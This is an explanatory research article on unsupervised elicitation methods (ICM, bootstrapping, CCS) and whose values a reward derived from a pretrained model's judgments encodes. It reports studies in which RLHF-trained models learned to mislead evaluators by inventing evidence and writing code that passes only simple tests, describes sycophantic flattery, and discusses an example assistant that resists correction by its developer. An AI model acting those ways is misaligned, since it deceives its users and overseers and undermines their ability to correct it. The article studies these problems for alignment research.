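# Whose values a reward elicited from a pretrained model's own judgments encodes

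## Background: rewards drawn from a model's own judgments, and three answers to whose values they hold

An elicited reward is a scoring rule for an AI assistant's answers that researchers derive from a language model's own judgments, without asking people which answers are better. Usually, paid workers compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their choices, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Replacing the workers with the language model may give better judgments on questions that people find hard, but it also removes the group whose values the reward most plainly contained. The reward could then encode the values of the developer who wrote the task description, the people who wrote the training text, or the human judges whose verdicts the model can predict.

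### From text prediction to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict each next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. The result is a *pretrained model*, or base model, which completes text and does not follow instructions. The researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that because prediction was the model's only training objective, it reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base, answered in two sentences.

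*Post-training* is the later training that makes the difference. The standard recipe for its value-laden part, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers trained the pretrained model to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual formulation, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers imply a probability that a labeler prefers A:

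P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices.

During reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. The training pushes the assistant towards whatever the labels favored, intentionally or not. Lambert warns that the score is at best a proxy, which an assistant can over-optimize unless developers restrain the process. Post-training today also includes rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, but a program can't check helpfulness and harmlessness in this way.

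When a reward is learned from human labels, one can at least say where its values came from. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers' own preferences also shaped the labels, because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) treated the reward model as the place where values enter the system, and complained that developers seldom released or rigorously evaluated it.

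### Why some researchers want to do without human labels

People judge badly when a task is hard or time is short, and a model trained on their judgments can gain reward from their errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: one for being correct, which developers want; one for looking correct to a hurried judge; and an automated imitation of that judge, which training maximizes. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program, and the study compared models before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 points on reading and 18 on programming. The trained models learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that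 passed the few simple tests evaluators were likely to try. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But the mechanism requires only a gap between what is right and what looks right, and that gap should widen as tasks become too hard for people to judge.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses no human labels at all. ICM searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the pretrained model can predict from one another. It is a form of *unsupervised elicitation*, the general name for methods that get labels for a task from a model without using correct or human-provided ones. The premise is that pretraining has already taught the model concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness,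 so post-training only has to bring them out. Lambert holds a similar view. He compares the pretrained model to a racing car's chassis, from which a good team gets far more speed over a season. He adds that the view fits light post-training better than the heavy reinforcement learning now used to train frontier models.

Even if the premise is true, it leaves open whose idea of helpfulness the model will apply. A model that has read enough to know what helpfulness is has also read enough to know what customers praise as helpful, what advertisers call helpful, and what a Victorian etiquette manual would have recommended. Asking for "the more helpful answer" does not specify which of these to use. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, who invented ICM, concede part of this point in a short companion statement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*. They write that the method gives limited control over the resulting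 behavior and still needs a task description or a set of principles from people.

### Three candidate answers

On the most hopeful account, the reward encodes the *developer's intent*, or what the developer meant by words such as "helpful". Developers sometimes explain this at length, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. The labeling task in the 2025 study by Wen and colleagues gave the model only a claim that one response "is more helpful and harmless than" another, to be marked true or false. So few words can convey the developer's intent only if the model's ordinary concept matches the developer's. If it does, the labels should be right by the developer's standards even where typical judges go wrong. The labels should be wrong where the developer uses a word in a private sense, as they were when the same researchers decided that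 the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun.

Another possibility is that the reward encodes the values of the *text distribution*, meaning the values expressed in the training text, in the proportions the model absorbed them. These proportions don't represent everyone equally, because people who write a lot, and whose writing ends up in the training set, count for more. On this account, the labels should favor the judgment that the text most often attaches to similar cases. Two models trained on different text should then label the same pair differently, even if the developer gives them the same prompt.

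The remaining candidate is the *predicted human verdict*, meaning that the reward encodes the model's forecast of what a human judge would say. The idea comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond, and its owners train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening in the vault. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", puts the system's own understanding of the scene into human terms. Another, the "human simulator", predicts what a person would believe after watching the camera footage. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Applied to values instead of facts, a human simulator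 would label as "better" whatever a judge would approve, even when the judge is mistaken. Its labels should change when the prompt describes a different judge.

Christiano and colleagues observed that any error in human training labels favors the human simulator, which copies the error. Unsupervised elicitation removes that pressure, but the model can still predict human verdicts because it learned to do so during pretraining on reviews, ratings and comment threads. The predicted human verdict is easy to confuse with the text distribution, since a model learns both from the same pages. The text distribution reflects what people wrote, whereas a predicted verdict is a guess at what one particular reader, who may be hurried or flattered, would pick.

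The labels may also reflect nobody's values. Some features of the examples are more *salient* to a pretrained model, meaning that it picks them up more readily, and the most salient feature may not be the one the developer asked about. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation methods on data with competing features, including whether a character agrees with an answer, a statement's political leaning, and extra punctuation. Labels that sort answers by their exclamation marks can be perfectly coherent, but a reward learned from them would encode a preference that no developer, writer or judge ever held.

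### Three pairs of answers

Three comparisons make the candidates easier to tell apart. In the first, a user submits a weak poem they wrote, and one answer points out the clichés and forced rhymes while the other calls the poem moving and ready to publish. In the second, a developer tells an assistant that it has a fault and will be retrained, and the assistant either accepts the correction or resists it, arguing that its present aims are good. The third concerns a contested moral question, whether the law should permit assisted dying, with one answer arguing for and the other against. The labels below follow from the candidates' definitions and from plausible guesses about texts and judges, not from experiments.

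| Pair | Developer's intent | Text distribution | Predicted human verdict | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak poem | Candid | Candid if the prompt evokes published criticism, flattering if it evokes friendly comment threads | Flattering if the judge is the poet, candid if the judge is a detached reader | All three, for a detached reader and a critical context |
| Correction by the developer | Accept | Unclear: fiction about defiant machines pulls towards resisting | Accept, in most cases | Intent and verdict; the text distribution only if it favors accepting |
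| Assisted dying | Neither side | The side with more weight in the text | The side the imagined judge takes | Text and verdict, if writers and judges lean the same way |

The poem shows that a judgment can depend heavily on who makes it, so "what a human would say" is an incomplete description unless it specifies which human. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that assistants praised poems, arguments and mathematical solutions more warmly when users said they liked or had written them, and that human preference data somewhat favored agreement with the user. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of flattering answers about 9% higher. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that users gave lower marks for respect and satisfaction to an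 assistant told to put accuracy first, though its tone may have lowered the marks as much as its candor did. But the preference for validation is neither strong nor universal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more validating answer had a 23-point advantage among voters on the open platform Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

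The correction pair matters most for safety, because an assistant that learned to resist correction would also resist having its other faults fixed. Developers' wishes are usually clear here. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* states that its models should follow a chain of command and not pursue the benefit of humanity on their own account, even where some people would disagree with the result. A contractor with ordinary instructions would probably also mark the accepting answer as better, unless the resisting one was unusually persuasive. It is harder to tell which answer the text distribution favors. Novels and films are full of machines that refuse to be switched off, but the training text also includes technical manuals, and essays arguing that AI systems should stay open to correction.

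The developer may want neither label on assisted dying. OpenAI encourages thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions as long as they promote no particular agenda, so it would presumably prefer a balanced answer, but a forced choice between two advocates doesn't offer one. Labels that favor either side add a moral position that the developer did not ask for, and the assistant learns it from the reward model. This case is plausible because *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments and trained an assistant on the resulting reward.

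Most comparisons in a benchmark are unlike these pairs. When a user asks how long to boil an egg and one answer is correct while the other is rude and wrong, the developer's intent, the bulk of the text and nearly any judge's verdict all favor the correct one. Agreement with human labels on such cases is good evidence that the model understood the task, but it doesn't show whose values the model applied. Suppose the three candidates coincide on 950 of 1,000 comparisons. Labels that follow the developer's intent and labels that forecast the human verdict can then differ on at most 50, so their accuracies can differ by at most five points. The scoring may also favor the forecast on those 50, because benchmarks measure accuracy against *golden labels*, the labels they count as correct, and Wen and colleagues took theirs for helpfulness and harmlessness from a majority vote of four people.

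## How labels are elicited without supervision, and where people's choices enter

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and researchers can use those probabilities to choose a label. For each pair of answers, Wen and colleagues gave the model a short document containing the user's query, the two responses, and a true-or-false claim about them. The document ended with "I think this Claim is", and the label was whichever of "True" and "False" had the higher probability. When the document contained only one comparison, the labels were often no better than guesses. They improve a great deal when the document opens with other comparisons that already have labels, because these examples show the model what kind of judgment comes next. ICM produces such examples when nobody has labeled any.

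### The score that ICM maximizes

ICM assigns a score to any set of labels and searches for a set with a high one. Most of the score comes from *mutual predictability*, or how well the model can predict each label from all the others. To measure it, the program hides one label, puts every other example into the prompt with its label, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for each example in turn and adds up the results. If x_i is the text of example i, y_i is its label and D is the whole set, then

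P(D) = Σ log p(y_i | x_i, all the other examples in D with their labels)

A label to which the model assigns probability 1 adds zero to P and a less probable one adds a negative number, so P is at most zero. The hope is that labels which all follow one familiar concept, such as harmlessness, will be easy to predict from each other, while labels that follow no concept won't be.

There is a trivial way to make labels predictable, though. A prompt in which every label is "True" makes another "True" very likely, whatever the next example is about. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, using a rule that the researchers supply. For comparisons, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. For mathematics problems, two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct. If I(D) is the number of contradictions, the full score is

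U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts against consistency. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50.

### A worked example with four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

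(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means writing code that passes them without doing its job.) Wen and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, so the ones below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is the probability of a label given the other three, and the logarithms are natural.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | P | Contradictions | U at α = 50 |
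|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| Reversed: True, False, True, False | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| All True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The all-True set contradicts itself twice, once on lying and once on testing, and the formula counts each contradiction in both orders, for a total of four. The set still gets the best score because four contradictions subtract four points, while a drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.9 subtracts almost eleven. Lowering α to 20 narrows the gap but leaves the all-True set just ahead, at −8.1 against −8.4.

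Wen and colleagues ran into the same problem with real data. Maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so they added a repair step. The program picks two examples whose labels contradict each other, tries every consistent way of labeling them, and takes the one with the highest U. For statements 1 and 2, that should be False and True. But in the published pseudocode, the program keeps the old labels unless the repair raises U. With the numbers above, repairs alone could never lead from the all-True set to the sensible one, because U would have to fall from −14 to −21. The repair step would work here only if the program applied repairs even when they lowered U.

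Consistency can't separate the sensible labels from the reversed ones, because neither set contains contradictions. The 81-point gap comes entirely from the difference between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The reversed labels are still somewhat predictable, since a model that has just seen three labels in favor of the worse conduct gives some probability to a fourth. But the model was also trained on a great deal of text in which people treat lying as harmful, which lowers that probability. The judgment that honesty is better than lying therefore enters the labels through the pretrained model's probabilities, with the word "harmless" as the only instruction. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that searches inside the model for a consistent true-or-false signal, lacks this influence. Its objective doesn't determine which end of the signal means "true", so Wen and colleagues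 had to try both and report the better result when they compared CCS with ICM.

The four statements help locate the source of the labels' values but, like the comparison about boiling an egg, can't show whose values the probabilities represent. Any values in the labels beyond the wording of the question must come from the pretrained model or from the people who set up the task.

### The search

ICM builds up one set of labels gradually, because two thousand examples have 2^2000 possible sets, far too many to score. Its procedure is modeled on simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck, and accepts fewer of them as it goes on.

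1. The program picks a few examples, typically eight, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example. This may be one that already has a label, which gives the program a chance to correct early mistakes. Unlabeled examples that could contradict a labeled one get extra weight, for instance a hundred times the usual.
3. It gives the example the label that the model finds more probable in light of the current set, and repairs any contradictions that result.
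4. It compares the new score with the old one. If U has risen, the change stays. If U has fallen by d points, the change stays with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines as the search goes on.

Then it returns to step 2. Starting with eight randomly labeled examples is a compromise. With no examples, the model has too little context to recognize the task, and with random labels on everything, the search tends to get stuck with a bad set of labels. When Wen and colleagues started from labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later rounds corrected many of the errors.

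The settings in step 4 determine how readily the set grows. P is a sum of negative numbers, so each additional label tends to lower it. At α = 50, a new label with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points if it doesn't make the other labels easier to predict. The program then keeps it 59% of the time in the first round but only about 5% of the time in the hundredth, when T has dropped to 1.8. A large α can therefore nearly halt the search. Wen and colleagues reported that a large value usually gave better labels but led the program to reject too many, and they sometimes lowered α to 20 or 30.

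Real conversations with an assistant can be thousands of words long, and a prompt has no room for hundreds of them. For such data, Wen and colleagues replaced the long prompt with training. The model first labels every example unaided. The program then divides the examples into groups, trains a copy of the model on all groups but one, and has that copy relabel the remaining group. Where two labels clash, the program keeps the one the model is more confident about and changes the other. After several rounds, the labels should be predictable from one another, as in the original version. Because this version starts from the model's own labels for the whole dataset instead of eight random labels, any slant in those initial labels goes into the training of every copy.

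### Bootstrapping, a cheaper procedure

ICM is slow because every check of the score requires the model to process each labeled example again, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues needed hours on four high-end chips to label 256 examples with the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B. They investigated which parts of ICM mattered and found that a much simpler method, *bootstrapping*, produced labels of similar quality.

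Bootstrapping labels examples in rounds, without an overall score or a search. The model first labels a random batch with no help. The program takes eight of these predictions, four "True" and four "False", and puts them at the top of a prompt as if they were established answers. The model uses this prompt to label a second batch. The program then fills a longer prompt with 128 predictions from the second batch, again half and half, and the model uses it to label the examples the researchers care about. Further rounds added little. The work grows only in proportion to the number of examples, and labeling 1,000 took about 40 minutes.

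A stronger version also enforces consistency after each round. Every comparison appears twice, once claiming that A is better and once claiming that B is better. The program labels the claim the model rates as more credible true and the other false. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried passing on only the most confident predictions, on the theory that easy cases should be labeled before hard ones, but over several rounds this was not much better than choosing predictions at random.

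A model can improve when given its own guesses as examples, partly because the examples mainly show it what the task is. On comparisons of helpfulness, one example with a random label worked nearly as well as a set of examples with correct labels. A random label carries no information about what is helpful, so the model must already have been able to judge helpfulness and needed only to be shown the form of the question. On mathematics problems, random labels helped less, and the second round of bootstrapping made a real difference.

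Researchers disagree about how much mutual predictability contributes to ICM's success. Wen and colleagues consider it the main reason the method works. In the forum discussion of their announcement, a researcher who had supervised follow-up experiments became more doubtful that it was essential. A reader who was replicating the method gave more credit to consistency and to the "semantic anchors" in the questions, words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness". Bootstrapping doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it picks each new label based on earlier ones, which tends to raise mutual predictability without measuring it.

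Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, treat the two methods as related. They measure the coherence of a set of labels by its probability, which they compute one label at a time, each in light of those before it. Simple bootstrapping approximates a search for sets that are coherent in this sense. ICM uses a two-way variant, in which each label depends on all the others. The difference matters for a set like the reversed one above. When labels come one at a time, the first must be plausible without support from the rest, but in ICM every label is supported by all the others. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have worried about circularity in systems of belief that work this way. The values still come from the same source in both methods. Qiu and colleagues write that the supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained prior", meaning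 the model's probabilities from pretraining.

### What people still decide

People supply no labels in these procedures, but they write the question, collect the examples, pick the model, set the rule for handling contradictions, tune the search and decide whether the result is good enough. Each of these decisions may or may not carry some of the developer's intent into the reward.

**The wording of the question.** People's choices enter most directly through the wording of the question. For the data behind a commercial assistant, Wen and colleagues asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". This phrase points the model to one family of concepts and rules out many others, such as length or literary style. It doesn't settle conflicts between the three adjectives, which may arise when a poet asks for an opinion of a weak poem. It also can't convey a private meaning, as the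 sun poems showed.

Adding a single word to a statement can change how a model judges it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* used statements that a particular group of people have a particular right, such as the right to own property, and counted a model's denial as an error. Errors became much rarer when the statements said that the group "should have" the right. The researchers took this as a sign that models have learned the human aspiration to equal treatment. A simpler reading is that the models treated "have" as a claim about the world, where many people lack rights on paper or in practice, and "should have" as a moral claim.

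The same study also shows how much of a moral theory a developer can lose by reducing it to a one-line claim, as the researchers had to do to test several theories. For deontology, the ethics of duty, the model judged whether an excuse was "a reasonable exemption". For utilitarianism, which in its classical form judges actions by the happiness they produce for everyone affected, it judged which of two experiences was "more pleasant". A model can label pleasantness perfectly without grasping how a utilitarian weighs one person's gain against another's loss. Sometimes the wording hardly matters. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods produced labels that tracked the speaker's political side more closely than the facts.

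A developer can say more with an assistant-style prompt, which describes the desired assistant before the question. Anthropic has long used such a prompt to make pretrained models behave like assistants, and a GitHub user, jareddk, posted the text in *TRAIN AN AI ASSISTANT TO BE HELPFUL AND HONEST*. It describes an AI that is "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", and that "doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful". A long series of sample conversations follows. In one, the assistant warns that its memory of an election in Bangladesh is hazy before giving the result it remembers. In another, a parent is angry that a daughter has criticized Thomas Jefferson, and the assistant asks some tactful questions, then confirms that Jefferson owned slaves and took advantage of his power over them.

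These conversations show things that three adjectives can't, including how to be candid with someone who would prefer to hear something else. They also show things the developer may not have meant to teach, such as a chatty tone. The prompt still leaves most conflicts unresolved, and it doesn't address whether an assistant should accept correction from its developer. Wen and colleagues mention using the prompt only for a baseline in which the model labeled each example without seeing any others, so it's unclear whether the prompt influenced the ICM labels.

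The page that jareddk posted also contains the instructions for human raters, which are hardly more detailed than the question put to the model. Raters should treat the AI "like a friend or an expert", pick the more helpful and honest response, and check facts where they can. Human raters fill the gaps in their instructions with their own values, but they can also ask what the developer meant, as OpenAI's contractors did in their chat room, while a pretrained model can only fill the gaps from its training text.

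Somebody has to choose the prompts and candidate answers that the model will compare. For their assistant, Wen and colleagues took prompts and pairs of answers from the collection that Anthropic had assembled to train its commercial models, and discarded only the human labels. This selection reflects the developer's priorities, because the reward will be most reliable on the subjects and kinds of difference that come up often, but it can't convey which answer the developer prefers. If no pair contrasts an assistant that accepts correction with one that resists it, the labels won't cover that question, and the reward model will have to extrapolate from other cases.

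Even after the labels are removed, human judgments can also affect which examples a dataset contains. The moral study drew on ETHICS, a benchmark that excludes ambiguous scenarios and keeps only those on which enough annotators agreed, for example four out of five. A model that labels ETHICS without supervision therefore labels only questions that people had already found easy to agree on.

Choosing a pretrained model means choosing the text it was trained on, and developers often know little about what is in that text. Wen and colleagues wanted to check whether Llama's training text contained their test questions, but they couldn't inspect it. A developer who trains the model in-house can filter or add text, and could convey some intent that way. For a developer who downloads a finished model, the choice of model can change the values in the labels without expressing any intention about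 them.

**The consistency rule.** Consistency rules mostly express logic, and good and bad values can satisfy a rule against contradictions equally well. But the rule for comparisons isn't fully neutral, because it can exclude ties. Read literally, it only forbids calling both claims true, so the model could declare a tie by calling both false. In the four-statement example, Wen and colleagues read it more strictly, as requiring the two labels to differ, and Shrivastava and colleagues enforced this reading in their procedure. Every comparison then has a winner, even the one on assisted dying, where the developer wanted none.

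Bootstrapping has the same difficulty with standalone claims, because its only labels are also "True" and "False". In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied bootstrapping to a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, and it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

A developer could set a more ambitious consistency rule, such as requiring that a poem get the same verdict whether the user or a stranger wrote it. This would remove flattery that depends on authorship, but it wouldn't determine whether that verdict should be harsh or kind.

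The weight α, the starting temperature and the number of initial examples are settings that don't describe anyone's values, but they can change the labels. Accidents of formatting can too. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in the original code ended with a stray space, which leads Llama models to predict a number next instead of a word, and that removing it improved the labels. Human judgment enters through the settings only if someone adjusts them while looking at human labels. Wen and colleagues avoided this by choosing α according to how fast the search ran.

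**The final evaluator.** Someone must decide whether an elicited reward is good enough to use. Wen and colleagues compared their assistants using Anthropic's production reward models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in one comparison and Claude 4 Opus's in another. Such an evaluator presumably reflects the developer's intent better than a one-line question does, since far more work went into it. It can reject a reward whose results look bad, but it also inherits errors from the human labels it learned from and, like golden labels, penalizes an elicited reward for departing from those errors. If a developer tries several sets of labels and keeps the one that scores best with a human-trained evaluator, human judgments again influence the result, by selecting whole rewards instead of single answers. Wen and colleagues also want people to check whether the model interprets written principles as the developer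 meant them.

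## Theory: what a consistency objective can single out

A pretrained model's probabilities reflect the judgments of many writers who disagree with one another, so a search for consistent, predictable labels has to favor some judgments over others. Several mathematical results help show which, although they were developed mainly for factual questions.

### What consistency rules out

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the earlier method that looks for a true-or-false signal inside a model, relies almost entirely on consistency. It presents each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. If p₁ and p₂ are the probe's outputs for the two versions, training minimizes the sum over all questions of

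(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 everywhere. CCS was designed in the hope that few things inside a model besides its knowledge would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions gives a probe with zero loss. Take an arbitrary property, such as whether a question contains the letter q, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the probe outputs p₁ = h and p₂ = 1 − h, the first term is (h − h)², which is zero, and the second is zero because one of the two outputs always is. Zero is the lowest possible loss, so a probe that detects the letter q is as good by this measure as one that detects the truth. A second theorem shows that any probe, including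 one with intermediate outputs, can be changed to give arbitrary answers without changing its loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A real probe can compute only simple functions of the model's activity, and which function it learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues object that nobody has a principled reason to expect these factors to favor knowledge. In their experiments, the probes often detected an inserted word or a character's opinion instead.

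The proof applies in full to one half of ICM's score, the count of contradictions. A thousand comparisons, each stated in both orders, allow 2^1000 sets of labels without contradiction, and one of those sets marks the answer with fewer commas as better every time. The proof doesn't apply to the other half, mutual predictability, which favors labels whose pattern the model can easily continue. If the model can't pick up the comma pattern, it can't predict those labels, and the set scores badly.

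Many patterns could pass that test. Farquhar and colleagues point out that representing what different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of these belief systems can be about as consistent as the truth, so they doubt that further consistency rules would remove them. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, proposed listing the few truth-like features that remain and picking out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reject this proposal because they expect the list to be long.

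A stricter kind of consistency has the same problem. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it responds identically to equivalent prompts, such as paraphrases. They prove that if the ideal model is coherent, replacing a model with the nearest coherent one brings it closer to the ideal on average. But the choice of replacement does not depend on what the ideal is.

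Suppose a model judging responses to the weak poem prefers the candid one with probability 0.7 under one phrasing of the question and 0.5 under another, equally common phrasing. By the usual measure of distance between probabilities, the nearest coherent model prefers candor with probability 0.60 under both. An ideal judge who always wants candor and one who always wants flattery are both coherent, so the guarantee applies to each. Replacing the original model with the coherent one reduces the average penalty for giving too little probability to the judge's choice by the same amount, 0.021, for both judges.

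### Which judge the search favors

Predictability has to do the choosing, then, and an idealized model shows how. Suppose the pretrained model treats any set of labels as the work of a judge z whose identity it doesn't know. A judge can be a type of person, a style of reviewing or a mechanical rule. The probability of label y for item x, given the labels D so far, is

P(y | x, D) = Σ_z P(z | D) · P(y | x, z)

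Here P(z | D) is the probability that judge z produced the labels so far, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that this judge would give label y to item x. Language models follow this formula only approximately, but it makes the effect of a search easy to calculate.

In a hypothetical example, judge A represents a widespread outlook and has a prior probability of 0.7. A weighs each case separately, so the model predicts each of A's verdicts with probability only 0.80. Judge B has a prior of 0.05 but is more regular, and the model predicts each of B's verdicts with probability 0.95. Other judges share the remaining quarter of the prior probability. If we ignore what each judge contributes to the probability of the other's labels, A's set of n labels has probability 0.7 × 0.80ⁿ and B's has probability 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ.

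| Number of labels | Probability of A's set | Probability of B's set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.048 |
| 15 | 0.0246 | 0.0232 |
| 16 | 0.0197 | 0.0220 |
| 100 | 0.00000000014 | 0.00030 |

A begins with a fourteenfold advantage, but B gains on A by a factor of 1.19 with every label. From 16 labels on, B's set is more probable, so a search for the most probable set would return it. At 100 labels, B's set is about two million times as probable as A's. This happens because how widely people hold a view counts only once, in the starting advantage, while the predictability of its verdicts counts again with every label.

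Confidence in this calculation means how confidently the model predicts a judge's verdicts, not how certain the judge is of them. A thoughtful person may be quite certain of each verdict and still be hard to predict, while a dogmatist or a one-line rule is easy to predict. A salient feature of the answers can therefore act as a judge with very predictable verdicts. For example, a rule that prefers the answer with more exclamation marks might have a prior of one in a thousand, but if the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each of the rule's verdicts, its labels overtake A's at 30 items and B's at 78.

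The prior affects ICM even less than this calculation suggests. ICM predicts each label from all the others, and a few labels are usually enough to identify the judge they come from. If A and B are the only judges and disagree about every item, B's set has the higher mutual predictability with four or more labels.

The judges could also agree about nearly everything. Suppose they give the same verdicts on 30 easy items and differ on the next. If there are no other judges, the model's probability for B rises from 7% to 93% over the easy items, because B was more predictable on them. The model therefore assigns a probability of 89% to B's verdict on the disputed item. In this way, questions about boiling eggs can determine whose verdicts the model favors on poems.

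Real judges are less uniform, and one who is predictable on easy items may be unpredictable on disputed ones, which would weaken the effect. Judges who share a verdict also add their weight together, so almost any judge that a search might select will call honesty less harmful than lying. A search that starts from eight random labels can get stuck on A's set even when B's scores higher.

Finally, the effect comes from searching for the single best set of labels. If a program drew whole sets at random, in proportion to their probability, judge A would produce the set 70% of the time, however many items there were. A's large share of the probability is spread over many slightly different sets, none of them very probable. Qiu and colleagues prove that a simple form of bootstrapping draws from exactly this distribution if it picks each new label at random according to the model's probabilities.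 The choice between drawing and maximizing therefore affects whether a common but varied outlook can survive.

### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues reach a similar result from information theory. An efficient code spends −log₂ p bits on a message of probability p, so the most probable set of labels is also the one with the shortest description. In the example above, judge B's labels for 100 items take 11.7 bits, of which 4.3 identify the judge and 7.4 record the verdicts. A's labels take 32.7 bits, although identifying A takes only half a bit.

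Their own example is an imaginary population in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide evenly among four combinations, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for either food. But because the majority is split four ways, each of its combinations has a probability of only 0.175. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, so it is the most coherent pair of answers.

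An experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that something similar can happen in practice. Qiu and colleagues gave the model 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and had it repeatedly rewrite each answer in light of the others. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed even though they were only a quarter of the total. Asked about photosynthesis, the model eventually wrote of "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call the setup lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups showed the same trend less consistently. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a finished assistant rather than a pretrained model.

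A preference for short descriptions clearly helps with factual questions, because a lie usually fits worse than the truth with everything else that someone says. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of related mathematics problems, and used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to judge them. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it judged them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group supported one another. The result is promising for judges that can't follow the work they are judging, though a lie that GPT-5 tells on request may be easier to catch than one that training has selected for being convincing.

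The main theorem concerns a method that has N correct labels and looks for a set of answers that both fits those labels and has a short description. A prior P, meaning a probability distribution over complete sets of answers, determines how long each description is. Leaving out a term that becomes negligible, the theorem says that with probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ E_Q[accuracy] − √(2·log₂(1/δ) / N) − √(2 / (N·log₂(1/δ))) · (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P))

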